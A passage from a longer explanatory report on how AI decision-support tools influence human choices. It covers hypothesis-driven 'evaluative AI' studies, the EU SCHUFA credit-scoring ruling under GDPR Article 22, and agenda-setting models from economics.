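Miller (2023) proposed the opposite design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which introduces two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

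Most decision-support tools recommend an option, and some also explain the recommendation. The explanation usually covers why that option is right and the others are wrong, so it isn't much help to a user who wants the best case for a different option. In what Miller calls "hypothesis-driven" support, or "evaluative AI", the user instead proposes a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it.

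Miller's argument rests partly on research into how people make good decisions. In one study of trainee anesthesiologists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that supplies such evidence on request would support that habit, while a recommendation may give the doctor something new to fixate on.

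The essay illustrates this with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the facts that support it, including the lesion's color and occasional bleeding, and the facts against it, including the lesion's asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding.

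Miller recommends this for important decisions that people make fairly rarely, because it takes more time and effort than reading a recommendation. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

### Equally accurate, with different mistakes

In the first experiments, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that hypothesis-driven support made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than recommendations did. But it also slightly increased under-reliance, which means failing to use the AI's help when the AI is right.

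A newer study found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK 16-word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some puzzles included words that suggested a false theme. One group had no AI. Three groups got recommendations from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70 percent.

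The groups were about equally accurate overall, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Two people can get the same number of puzzles right while making different mistakes, as in this invented example with 50 real themes and 50 false ones.

| | Real themes found | Real themes missed | False themes accepted | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
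| Lenient person | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

Benk and Miller measured this strictness with a formula from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that someone accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at 0. The strict person's rates of 60 and 20 percent convert to 0.25 and −0.84, so their threshold is −½ × (0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29. The lenient person's threshold is about −0.29, but the two are equally good at telling real themes from false ones.

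A recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI. Adding a way to explore alternatives barely changed the drop (0.21), while adding an explanation increased it to 0.34. Evidence alone lowered the threshold by 0.09, which could be due to chance. People took longer with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at spotting themes, but this knowledge didn't affect their threshold.

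The study is good evidence that accuracy measures can miss a change in how people decide, but weaker evidence that withholding the recommendation prevents the change. The evidence-only group's threshold was only 0.10 higher than the plain-recommendation group's, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06.

Calling the change a "bias" is also debatable. Participants without AI were very cautious about saying a theme was present, and a lower threshold means fewer missed themes as well as more false ones. The puzzles had right answers, but they didn't show which kind of mistake is worse, because that depends on the task. A police analyst matching suspects to evidence should worry about false matches, because they can lead to false accusations. A doctor screening for cancer may prefer a lower threshold, since a missed tumor is usually worse than an unnecessary second test.

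### Feedback on the user's own plan

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea on a task with no single right answer. They had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. Participants revised the portfolio twice as the simulated market changed, each time with a different assistant built on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote down their plan and reasons, and the assistant then returned the text with its feedback inserted in bold.

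| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

People examined fewer funds when they used RecommendAI, even though it left every fund available. A recommendation can narrow the options a person considers without removing any. In this study, RecommendAI had suggested 45 percent of the trades people made with it. With ExtendAI, 23 percent of trades differed from the person's original plan. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that RecommendAI had twice the influence.

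Both assistants led people to spread their money more widely, with ExtendAI slightly more effective across countries and RecommendAI across industries. The researchers ran no significance tests because the study was small and exploratory, so a larger study may not find the same differences. The gap between confidence and satisfaction with RecommendAI could mean people trusted its suggestions too much, or found it easier to blame the assistant when their investments did badly.

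People who wanted to stay in control often preferred ExtendAI, but some found its feedback too vague to act on. Others had already made up their minds, including one who admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Feedback can make people more confident in a bad plan of their own, particularly if the assistant is too polite, and some participants found ExtendAI overly positive. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that timing matters, because advice that comes too early can anchor people, while advice that comes after they have worked out a full plan may not change anything.

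### Choosing what counts as evidence

The designers of ExtendAI told it to base its feedback on long-term potential and how widely a portfolio spread its risk, and to leave out how funds were likely to perform in the near future. This suited the imaginary investor, but some participants wanted to respond to the latest market news, found the feedback too general and ignored it. Although ExtendAI rarely recommended a specific fund, its feedback directed attention to some goals and away from others.

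Miller's skin tool also selects among options when it highlights three of seven diagnoses. Miller suggests highlighting any diagnosis that is close enough in probability to the most likely one. The fire game uses nearly the same rule, but here the doctor can still choose a diagnosis that the tool doesn't highlight. Suppose the tool gives basal cell carcinoma a 60 percent chance, a precancerous patch 35 percent and melanoma, a much more dangerous cancer, 5 percent. If it highlights everything within 30 percentage points of the leader, it won't highlight melanoma, even though a 5 percent chance of melanoma may be the most important fact about the case. The right cutoff depends on how bad it would be to miss each disease, so a designer can't set it from the probabilities alone.

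The tool must also choose which facts to list and in what order. A patient who asks about knee surgery might see the expected gain in mobility, the risk of infection and the length of the hospital stay. If the list leaves out how long they would be unable to care for a child, the patient may not think of it. Listing every fact wouldn't solve this, because nobody could read them all, and Miller himself sees value in a tool that prioritizes the most important information.

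A tool that responds only to the options a person proposes can also miss relevant ones. If a patient never mentions exercise, the tool will never show the evidence for it. Miller allows the tool to suggest hypotheses for this reason, but then someone has to decide which ones it suggests.

Miller compares five kinds of decision support and acknowledges that none of them, including evaluative AI, helps with working out what the people affected care about.

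A tool that withholds a recommendation can still influence the decision. When ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, the tool went on recommending detention. A hypothesis-driven tool would have to drop both recommendations and show officers the case for each option. ICE would still choose which facts appeared on each side.

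## Credit scores as decisions in the SCHUFA judgment

ICE defended its detention tool by arguing that officers, not software, made every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that its clients made the decisions, but the EU's highest court rejected that argument.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It does this by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret.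 It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

That left OQ with no one to explain the decision. The lender had made it but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but said it hadn't made a decision. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score can itself be a decision.

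### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Someone subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved."

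Read literally, Article 22 would never apply to a decision-support tool, because a person always makes the final choice. A bank could avoid it by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommended refusal. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the CJEU had never interpreted the article before OQ's case.

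### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court examined these conditions in turn.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision." The Court noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and that the regulation's introduction says a decision "may include a measure." It concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

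The Court needed only one paragraph to find that the decision was solely automated, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's software produced the scores automatically. This follows only because the Court had already treated the score as the decision. A bank employee who reads the score afterward plays no part in calculating it, so the employee's involvement no longer takes the case outside Article 22.

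The Court based its assessment of the effect on the applicant on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank issues the refusal.

The Court reasoned that if scoring counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, agencies would escape the restrictions on automated decisions even though their scores largely determined the outcome. Applicants couldn't demand an explanation from the agency, because it would have made no decision. Even if Article 22 covered the bank's refusal, the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain the score. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and gave it as a further reason to read "decision" broadly.

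The ruling has larger consequences than a right to an explanation, because the CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency whose score counts as a decision therefore needs to qualify for one of the article's three exceptions. Germany has a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it met the requirements for an exception, partly because it regulates how people use a score and not how an agency creates one. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law qualifies.

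### Two lenders and one score

Under the ruling, an agency's score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court didn't say how strongly, though at one point it describes the score as playing "a determining role", which sounds like a higher standard. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observes that the Court left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

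Suppose Lender A refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores and Lender B refuses 60 percent. A behaves like the banks that the Wiesbaden court described, so it almost certainly draws strongly on the score. B is much harder to classify, because 60 percent isn't "almost all" but the score may still be the main reason for many of its refusals.

As in Utah's bail courts, the follow rate alone doesn't show how many decisions the tool changed. The table adds invented figures for what each lender would have done without the score.

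| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the score | 980 | 600 |
| Refusals without the score | 950 | 200 |
| Additional refusals | 30 | 400 |

A's staff would have refused nearly all of these people anyway, based on their incomes and debts. B's staff override the score far more often than A's do, but the score changes many more of their decisions.

A court can work out the first row from a lender's files. The lender would have to decide some applications without seeing the score to fill in the second row, and an applicant like OQ cannot make it do so.

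The follow rate also depends on which applicants the court counts. If Lender A receives another 1,000 applications from people with high scores and approves only 600 because the rest have no steady income, its follow rate falls to 79 percent (1,580 of 2,000 cases). A lender's lawyers would have reason to prefer that figure, but the Wiesbaden finding concerned only low scores, so 98 percent is the better comparison.

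Under this test, if the agency sends the same score to both lenders, it may have made a decision about the applicant in one case and not in the other. This depends on how each lender uses the score, which the agency may not know.

### A refusal within one minute

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the ruling to an easier case. In October 2023, a man applied through an agent for an energy contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. He received two emails within one minute, one welcoming him as a customer and the other rejecting him because of his credit rating. He said the credit agency KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, where higher is worse. A letter from the supplier indicated that its system automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

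KSV1870 called its rating a "simple recommendation" and said it had no influence over the supplier's criteria. According to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, it also said publicly that its scores had no significant influence on its clients' decisions. The authority found instead that the score was a decisive criterion and perhaps the only one, since nobody could have checked the application, decided on it and written a rejection in a minute.

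The authority held that both companies had made automated decisions, the agency by rating the man and the supplier by refusing him, but that only the agency's was unlawful. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts. It received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that spending 30 minutes on each would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The agency, KSV1870, had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and no law authorized what it did.

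The authority's calculation favours the supplier because it assumes that staff would have to review every application. The software could accept applicants with good scores and leave only those with bad scores to staff. If one applicant in ten had a bad score, that would be 600 reviews a month, or about two full-time employees. Using the volume of applications to justify automation also makes it easiest to justify for the companies that use it on the most people.

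noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the man, announced the decision as a win. It is a fairly narrow one, because the ban on scoring without consent covers only his data, and only scores used for automated decisions. The requirement to explain may matter more to other people. The authority found that both companies had told him too little, and ordered them to explain which data produced his score and how much each item mattered. It cited a CJEU ruling from February 2025, under which handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but telling someone how different data would have changed the result may be.

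In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator also fined a finance company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit and the company failed to explain the refusals adequately. The company accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced because the company cooperated, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* presents the Austrian and Hamburg cases as applications of the SCHUFA ruling. But neither case resembles Lender B's or tests the limits of "draws strongly", because software made the final decision in both.

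German courts have disagreed about when an agency must explain its scores. In April 2025, LG München II (2025), a regional court, dismissed a claim against a company that used scoring. It held that the company could keep its algorithm secret and did not have to explain the logic of a score without an automated decision under Article 22. In the same month, another regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), rejected the trade-secret defense and ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected a score and with what weight. That November, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to explain how it arrived at a score of 85.96 percent for a consumer who later could not get a loan, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports.

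In the Austrian case, the man could tell that the decision was automated because the refusal came so quickly. If the supplier had waited a day to send the second email, he would have had much less evidence that nobody had looked at his application.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. Its version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule permitting them on three legal grounds. Business groups defended the change in a June paper published by SPCR (2026), a Czech industry confederation, arguing that it would make the law clearer and more consistent with the AI Act.

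The change could matter even though Article 22 already allows automated decisions on three grounds, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously. The CJEU also relied on the existing wording when it described the article as a ban.

National governments seem reluctant to make the change. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. A later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council announced an agreed position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society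 for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't list Article 22 among the main changes in that position.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and then has to negotiate with the Council. Until they agree, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling remain in force.

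### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem by regulating human oversight of the tool. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that inform or recommend human decisions.

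Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk under the Act, but Article 14 doesn't apply to them yet. It was due to take effect for them in August 2026. The Council adopted a postponement on June 29 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026), and the amendments have been in force since July (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

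Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still made worse diagnoses after reading wrong suggestions. A lender could train its staff about the bias and give them a working override button, and they might still refuse 98 percent of people with low scores. The lender might then comply with Article 14 of the AI Act while drawing strongly on the score under Article 22 of the GDPR. The two rules are compatible, but complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

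### What a follow rate can and can't establish

An obvious objection to the test is that people follow accurate scores. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score may have checked each file and found that the score was usually right. If so, a high follow rate doesn't show that the lender let the agency decide.

This is a fair objection to using the follow rate to determine who really decided, but it is weaker against the Court's aim. The judges wanted applicants to be able to find out why they were refused and to challenge mistakes. Even a score that is accurate overall is sometimes wrong about an individual, and the more closely lenders follow it, the harder such a mistake is to escape. KSV1870 gave the Austrian man a better score after he complained, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. The objection is stronger against the ban, which can make an agency's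 score unlawful even when it is accurate and lenders follow it for good reasons.

A test based on how often lenders follow the score would also reward pointless overrides. Lender A could follow the score less often by approving some low-scoring applicants at random, which would help a few of them but wouldn't make its decisions more thoughtful. Regulators would do better to ask what the lender's staff look at besides the score, and whether that information ever changes the outcome.

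The ruling also makes the agency responsible for an outcome it may not control. The energy supplier refused the man because his score of 403 was above its cutoff of 400. With a cutoff of 410, he would have got the contract. The Austrian authority sensibly treated the score and the refusal as separate decisions, each needing its own legal basis.

The "draws strongly" test is harder to apply to a tool that offers a list of options than to a credit score, which is one number that a lender either acts on or doesn't. Suppose the knee clinic's software lists surgery, injections and waiting but leaves out exercise. A patient who picks any of the three has stayed within the list, so the follow rate is 100 percent even if the patient ignored the software's ranking. If that counted as drawing strongly on the list, almost every list would be a decision.

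The Court's argument about the gap in protection applies better to lists of options. The patient's doctor may not know why exercise is missing from the list, and the software company, which does know, can say that it only supplied information. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's regulator pointed out that AI systems often do preparatory work similar to a credit agency's, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the Court ruled only on credit agencies' scores, and other courts may not extend its reasoning to lists of options.

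## When presenting a tradeoff amounts to deciding it

A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score may have left the decision to the credit agency, or it may have reached the same view on its own. Economists and political scientists studied this kind of problem long before AI tools existed, in companies whose directors approve managers' proposals and in towns whose voters approve officials' budgets. Their models explain how someone without the right to decide can still control the outcome.

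### Control without the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company but limited control of its board.

In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always say no. The superior can investigate too, but that takes effort, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be a mistake. A superior who knows nothing about the projects therefore does best to approve the recommendation, if the two people's interests overlap enough. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, although the superior keeps the formal authority.

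Leaving out the cost of the superior's own effort, the superior can expect a payoff of:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the value of the best project for the superior. E is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. α is the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favorite project.

In an example with invented numbers, a doctor is the superior and a treatment tool is the subordinate. The best treatment is worth 10. The doctor has time to research the options properly for 30 percent of patients. The tool finds its top-ranked treatment for 90 percent of patients, and that treatment is worth 80 percent as much as the best one on average. The expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.04, and the tool's ranking determines the treatment for 63 percent of patients (0.7 × 0.9). If a heavier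 workload lets the doctor research the options for only 10 percent of patients, the tool's ranking determines the treatment for 81 percent, but the payoff falls only to 7.48. The doctor has lost most of their control without being careless, and may not notice much harm.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Both are common where people use decision-support tools. Kentucky's judges, for instance, set bail within a few minutes.

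Unlike a human subordinate, a program has no career to advance. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest in gaining control for its own sake, so the gap between formal authority and actual control moves to the people who design and configure it. In the doctor's case, α depends on what those people programmed the tool to maximize. Control can also shift without anyone intending it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that users may start deferring to a system simply because it seems more competent than they are, which gives it informal authority.

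People can lose control even when they are fully informed, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model a superior who knew everything would have full control.

### A budget vote that ends at 80

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which only one official or committee, the "agenda setter", can make proposals. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as zero or last year's budget.

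In a simple example, a voter wants spending of 50, current spending is 20, and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The agenda setter wants 100. A proposal of 100 would fail, because it is 50 away from what the voter wants and the current level is only 30 away. But the voter will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 away, so the setter proposes 80 and wins. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters say yes when they are indifferent. Otherwise the setter can propose 79.)

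The voter had formal authority, complete information and a real chance to refuse, but the outcome was still exactly as far from 50 as before. The setter got the whole benefit of the change.

The fallback determines how much the setter can get. For any fallback below 50, the highest proposal that can pass is 100 minus the fallback. The setter can get only 60 if spending would otherwise stay at 40, but the full 100 if it would drop to zero. Surprisingly, Romer and Rosenthal point out, voters may be better off when officials can impose some taxes without asking them, because this improves the fallback.

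Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit, which started from a figure based on the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. In many districts the limit was zero or very low. Between 1987 and 1990, the state instead guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

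A short list of options has the most influence on the people who are worst off. A patient at the knee clinic who refuses every option is left with the pain they already have. If the clinic's software offers only surgery, a patient with mild pain can easily refuse, but one who can barely walk will probably accept, even if they would have preferred injections.

### Asking for something else

If the voter could propose 50, it would win. Romer and Rosenthal note that open competition between proposals normally leads to the level the median voter wants, although with several voters a fallback can produce cycles in which every proposal loses to another.

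The setter may even choose to offer more options. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), the setter doesn't know exactly what the other side wants, so a single ambitious proposal might fail. Under fairly general conditions, the setter does best by offering a menu of every option between the fallback and the setter's own ideal. The voter in the example would then pick 50, and the setter would lose most of its power.

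A long menu helps only if it includes something close to what the person wants. Suppose a voter wants 50, will be left with 20 if they refuse, and may choose any whole number from 70 to 100. The voter has 31 options and will choose 70, because it is closer to 50 than 20 is. Kartik and colleagues also find that the setter offers less choice when the two sides are more likely to agree, because a refusal is less likely. If the same is true of software, a company whose users usually accept its suggestions has the least reason to show them a wide range.

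It also matters who writes the next proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals can get its favorite outcome in many realistic settings, regardless of where spending starts. That result applies to legislatures, where a different majority can pass each proposal. A single patient who keeps asking a chat assistant for alternatives has more protection, because they can refuse any that looks worse to them. But the assistant still writes and describes every alternative. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) find in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* that a setter who also controls some of the information gains additional power when the two sides' interests differ enough.

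All of these choosers can judge the options in front of them. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, consider a chooser who can't. In their example, each workable policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the chooser, where x varies by policy and averages 1, so a policy picked at random benefits both on average. If the proposer picks the policy with the highest x out of three, that x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, and the chooser can still expect to gain a little. With four policies it averages 2.08, so the chooser should expect to lose and refuse. The chooser should therefore trust a proposal less when the proposer had more options to pick from.

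Requiring the proposer to offer two options helps in this example, because the chooser can then safely accept with up to six policies in the pool. But when the pool is large, a short menu can be less trustworthy than a single proposal, because the proposer can include one decent option for people who can tell the difference and fill the rest with options that suit itself. In the example, someone who can't evaluate the options in a large pool should choose from the menu only if it contains at least 37 percent of them. The delivery-planning assistant in Ceyhan's tests showed about six plans out of nearly 5,000. That isn't a problem if the assistant is designed to serve the manager's goals, but it would be if the maker earned a commission on some of the plans.

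### The argument that the maker has decided

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, states the basic worry. Whoever controls which alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The full argument has four premises:

1. People choose among the options and considerations in front of them.
2. The tool fixes what those are.
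3. Another defensible presentation would have led to another choice.
4. The person can't readily see or undo the presentation.

If all four premises are true, it seems that the tool's maker has settled the tradeoff and the person has only confirmed it. Each premise faces a serious objection.

### People bring their own considerations

People override decision-support tools, in some cases more often than they follow them. Judges in Utah usually demanded cash bail even when their tool recommended release, and judges in Virginia were often lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. The judges were evidently using considerations that the tools hadn't given them.

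When a judge overrides a tool's recommendation, the tool didn't settle that case, but it may still have influenced others. The American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia reports that judges vary greatly in how closely they follow the recommendations. The same recommendation may therefore settle the matter for one judge and make no difference to another.

To override a tool, people also need to know what other options exist. A judge knows every kind of bail without software, but a patient with an unfamiliar disease may never have heard of a treatment the tool leaves out. The claim that people choose among the options in front of them is therefore much more accurate for beginners than for professionals making a familiar choice.

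### Every presentation influences people

If the clinic stopped using its software, patients would learn their options from a doctor, a leaflet or a neighbor, and each of these sources would also leave things out. The author of a leaflet influences patients' medical decisions but doesn't make them, so influencing a choice is not the same as making it.

This objection is correct, so influencing a choice can't be enough to count as deciding it. But influence comes in degrees, and the budget vote suggests a way to measure it. A voter free to propose anything would get 50 but got 80 when faced with a single proposal, so the setter's control raised the result by 30. A leaflet that moves the result from 50 to 52 also has influence, but it would be odd to say that its author set the budget.

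The premise is also weak because the tool may not be what fixed the options. In the Austrian energy case, the credit agency made the tool, but its customer, the energy supplier, chose the cutoff, so the agency can hardly have settled the tradeoff.

### True information changes choices too

A patient who learns that surgery carries a 5 percent risk of infection may choose exercise instead. Mentioning the risk would then have changed the choice, but few people would say that whoever mentioned it had made the decision, since advice is often meant to change someone's mind.

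A fair test of the premise therefore has to compare presentations that are both accurate and contain the same relevant facts. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem meets this standard because only the wording changed. The trial with planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions doesn't, because a false suggestion isn't a defensible alternative. In practice, fairness is harder to judge because no screen can hold every fact. Two honest designers might each list six facts about knee surgery and have only four in common.

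Hullman and colleagues argue that many studies give participants too little information to work out the best answer. That criticism matters less here, because the premise requires only that the choice would have been different, not that it was wrong.

People are easiest to sway when they are almost indifferent between the options, which is also when swaying them does the least harm. Suppose the cancer patient choosing between 24 months with side effects and 18 healthy months values a month with side effects at 0.74 of a healthy month. The aggressive treatment is then worth 17.76 healthy months to them, so a ranking that steers them toward it leaves them about a week worse off by their own standards. If they value such a month at 0.5, the same ranking leaves them six months worse off. A study that counts only how many choices changed would treat the two cases alike.

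### Disclosure may be enough

A tool's maker could reply that it hides nothing. If the list is labeled "ranked by length of survival only", the patient can take that into account, and the decision is their own.

Disclosure helps with part of the problem when it tells people something they can use in the case at hand. Doctors did better when a traffic-light signal marked particular suggestions as doubtful, while a general course on AI didn't fully protect them.

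But the voter in the budget example needed another option. A label reading "the proposer prefers high spending" wouldn't have helped, because the voter already knew everything. Similarly, telling a patient that the clinic's list is incomplete helps little if they can't find out what is missing.

A warning that people can't act on may do harm. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, choosers know that the proposer has selected its proposal strategically. In one version of the example, with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the chooser can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84 percent of the time, but choosers accept only 34 percent of proposals. When few choosers can evaluate proposals, helping more of them do so can benefit both sides, mainly because choosers then accept more of the good proposals. By the same logic, a clinic that wants patients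 to trust its list should help them check it, not just tell them that someone chose it.

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. A tool's presentation settles a tradeoff for someone when a fair alternative presentation would have changed their choice by an amount that matters to them, and they had no practical way to find or restore what was missing. The compromise treatment plan from the clinic example is a clear case. Another reasonable scoring rule would rank it first, but a patient who sees only the top-ranked plan won't discover it no matter how they adjust the weights.

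### Four tests and eight cases

Courts, researchers and designers use different tests to judge how much a tool controls a decision.

The easiest test is to count how often people follow the output. The SCHUFA judgment uses a similar test, which is whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. But the voter would accept a proposal of 50, which is exactly what they want, as readily as one of 80, which gives them nothing, so the follow rate is 100 percent in both cases. The rate can also change while the tool stays the same, as *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found among judges facing an election.

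A better measure of influence is whether people would choose differently if they saw the same tradeoff presented in another fair way. Testing this requires an experiment and agreement on what counts as fair.

An inspector can more easily check whether the person can revise the options and weights, by trying it in the software. The inspector should also look at the person's working conditions, because an override button meets only part of the standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*. The paper counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else.

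The remaining test is whether the tool supplied facts or values. This helps show whether the tool's influence is a problem, though not how large the influence is. If a tool predicts well, people may benefit from following it more, as most of the judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have. But accurate predictions can't establish how much risk a court should accept.

The table applies the tests to the eight cases.

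| Case | How often did people follow it? | Would another fair presentation change the choice? | Could people revise the options and weights? | Facts or values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE detention tool | Almost always for "detain", less than half the time for "release" | Probably; releases halved after the update | Officers could override it; detainees couldn't even see it | Values, expressed as risk levels |
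| Kentucky bail recommendation | In roughly 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases | Yes; it raised lenient bail by 30–40% near the cutoff | Judges could override it but not move the cutoff | Values: how much risk to accept |
| Risk scores in the jail and loan experiment | There was no recommendation to follow | Unclear, because the score also added information | Participants decided freely but may not have noticed the effect | Facts, which may have changed the weight given to risk |
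| Wording of AI medical analyses | Unclear | Not tested on people; up to 16% of answers changed in a simulation | Readers could keep their own answer but saw only one wording | Facts, with some emphasis |
| Wrong suggestions to doctors in Pakistan | Often enough to lower accuracy | Not applicable, because the suggestions were false | Yes; doctors could consult references and disagree | Facts, some of them false |
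| Language models' advice on medical dilemmas | Nobody measured it | Unknown for patients, though models differ in their advice | Partly; reversing a value led to unusual advice in 23% of trials | Values |
| Blocked moves in the firefighting game | Always, since players couldn't select a blocked move | Yes; results depended on how many moves stayed open | No | Facts about how to reach a shared goal |
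| SCHUFA credit scores | Almost always for low scores | Unknown | Lenders could set their own rules; applicants could only dispute the data | A prediction, to which lenders added a cutoff |

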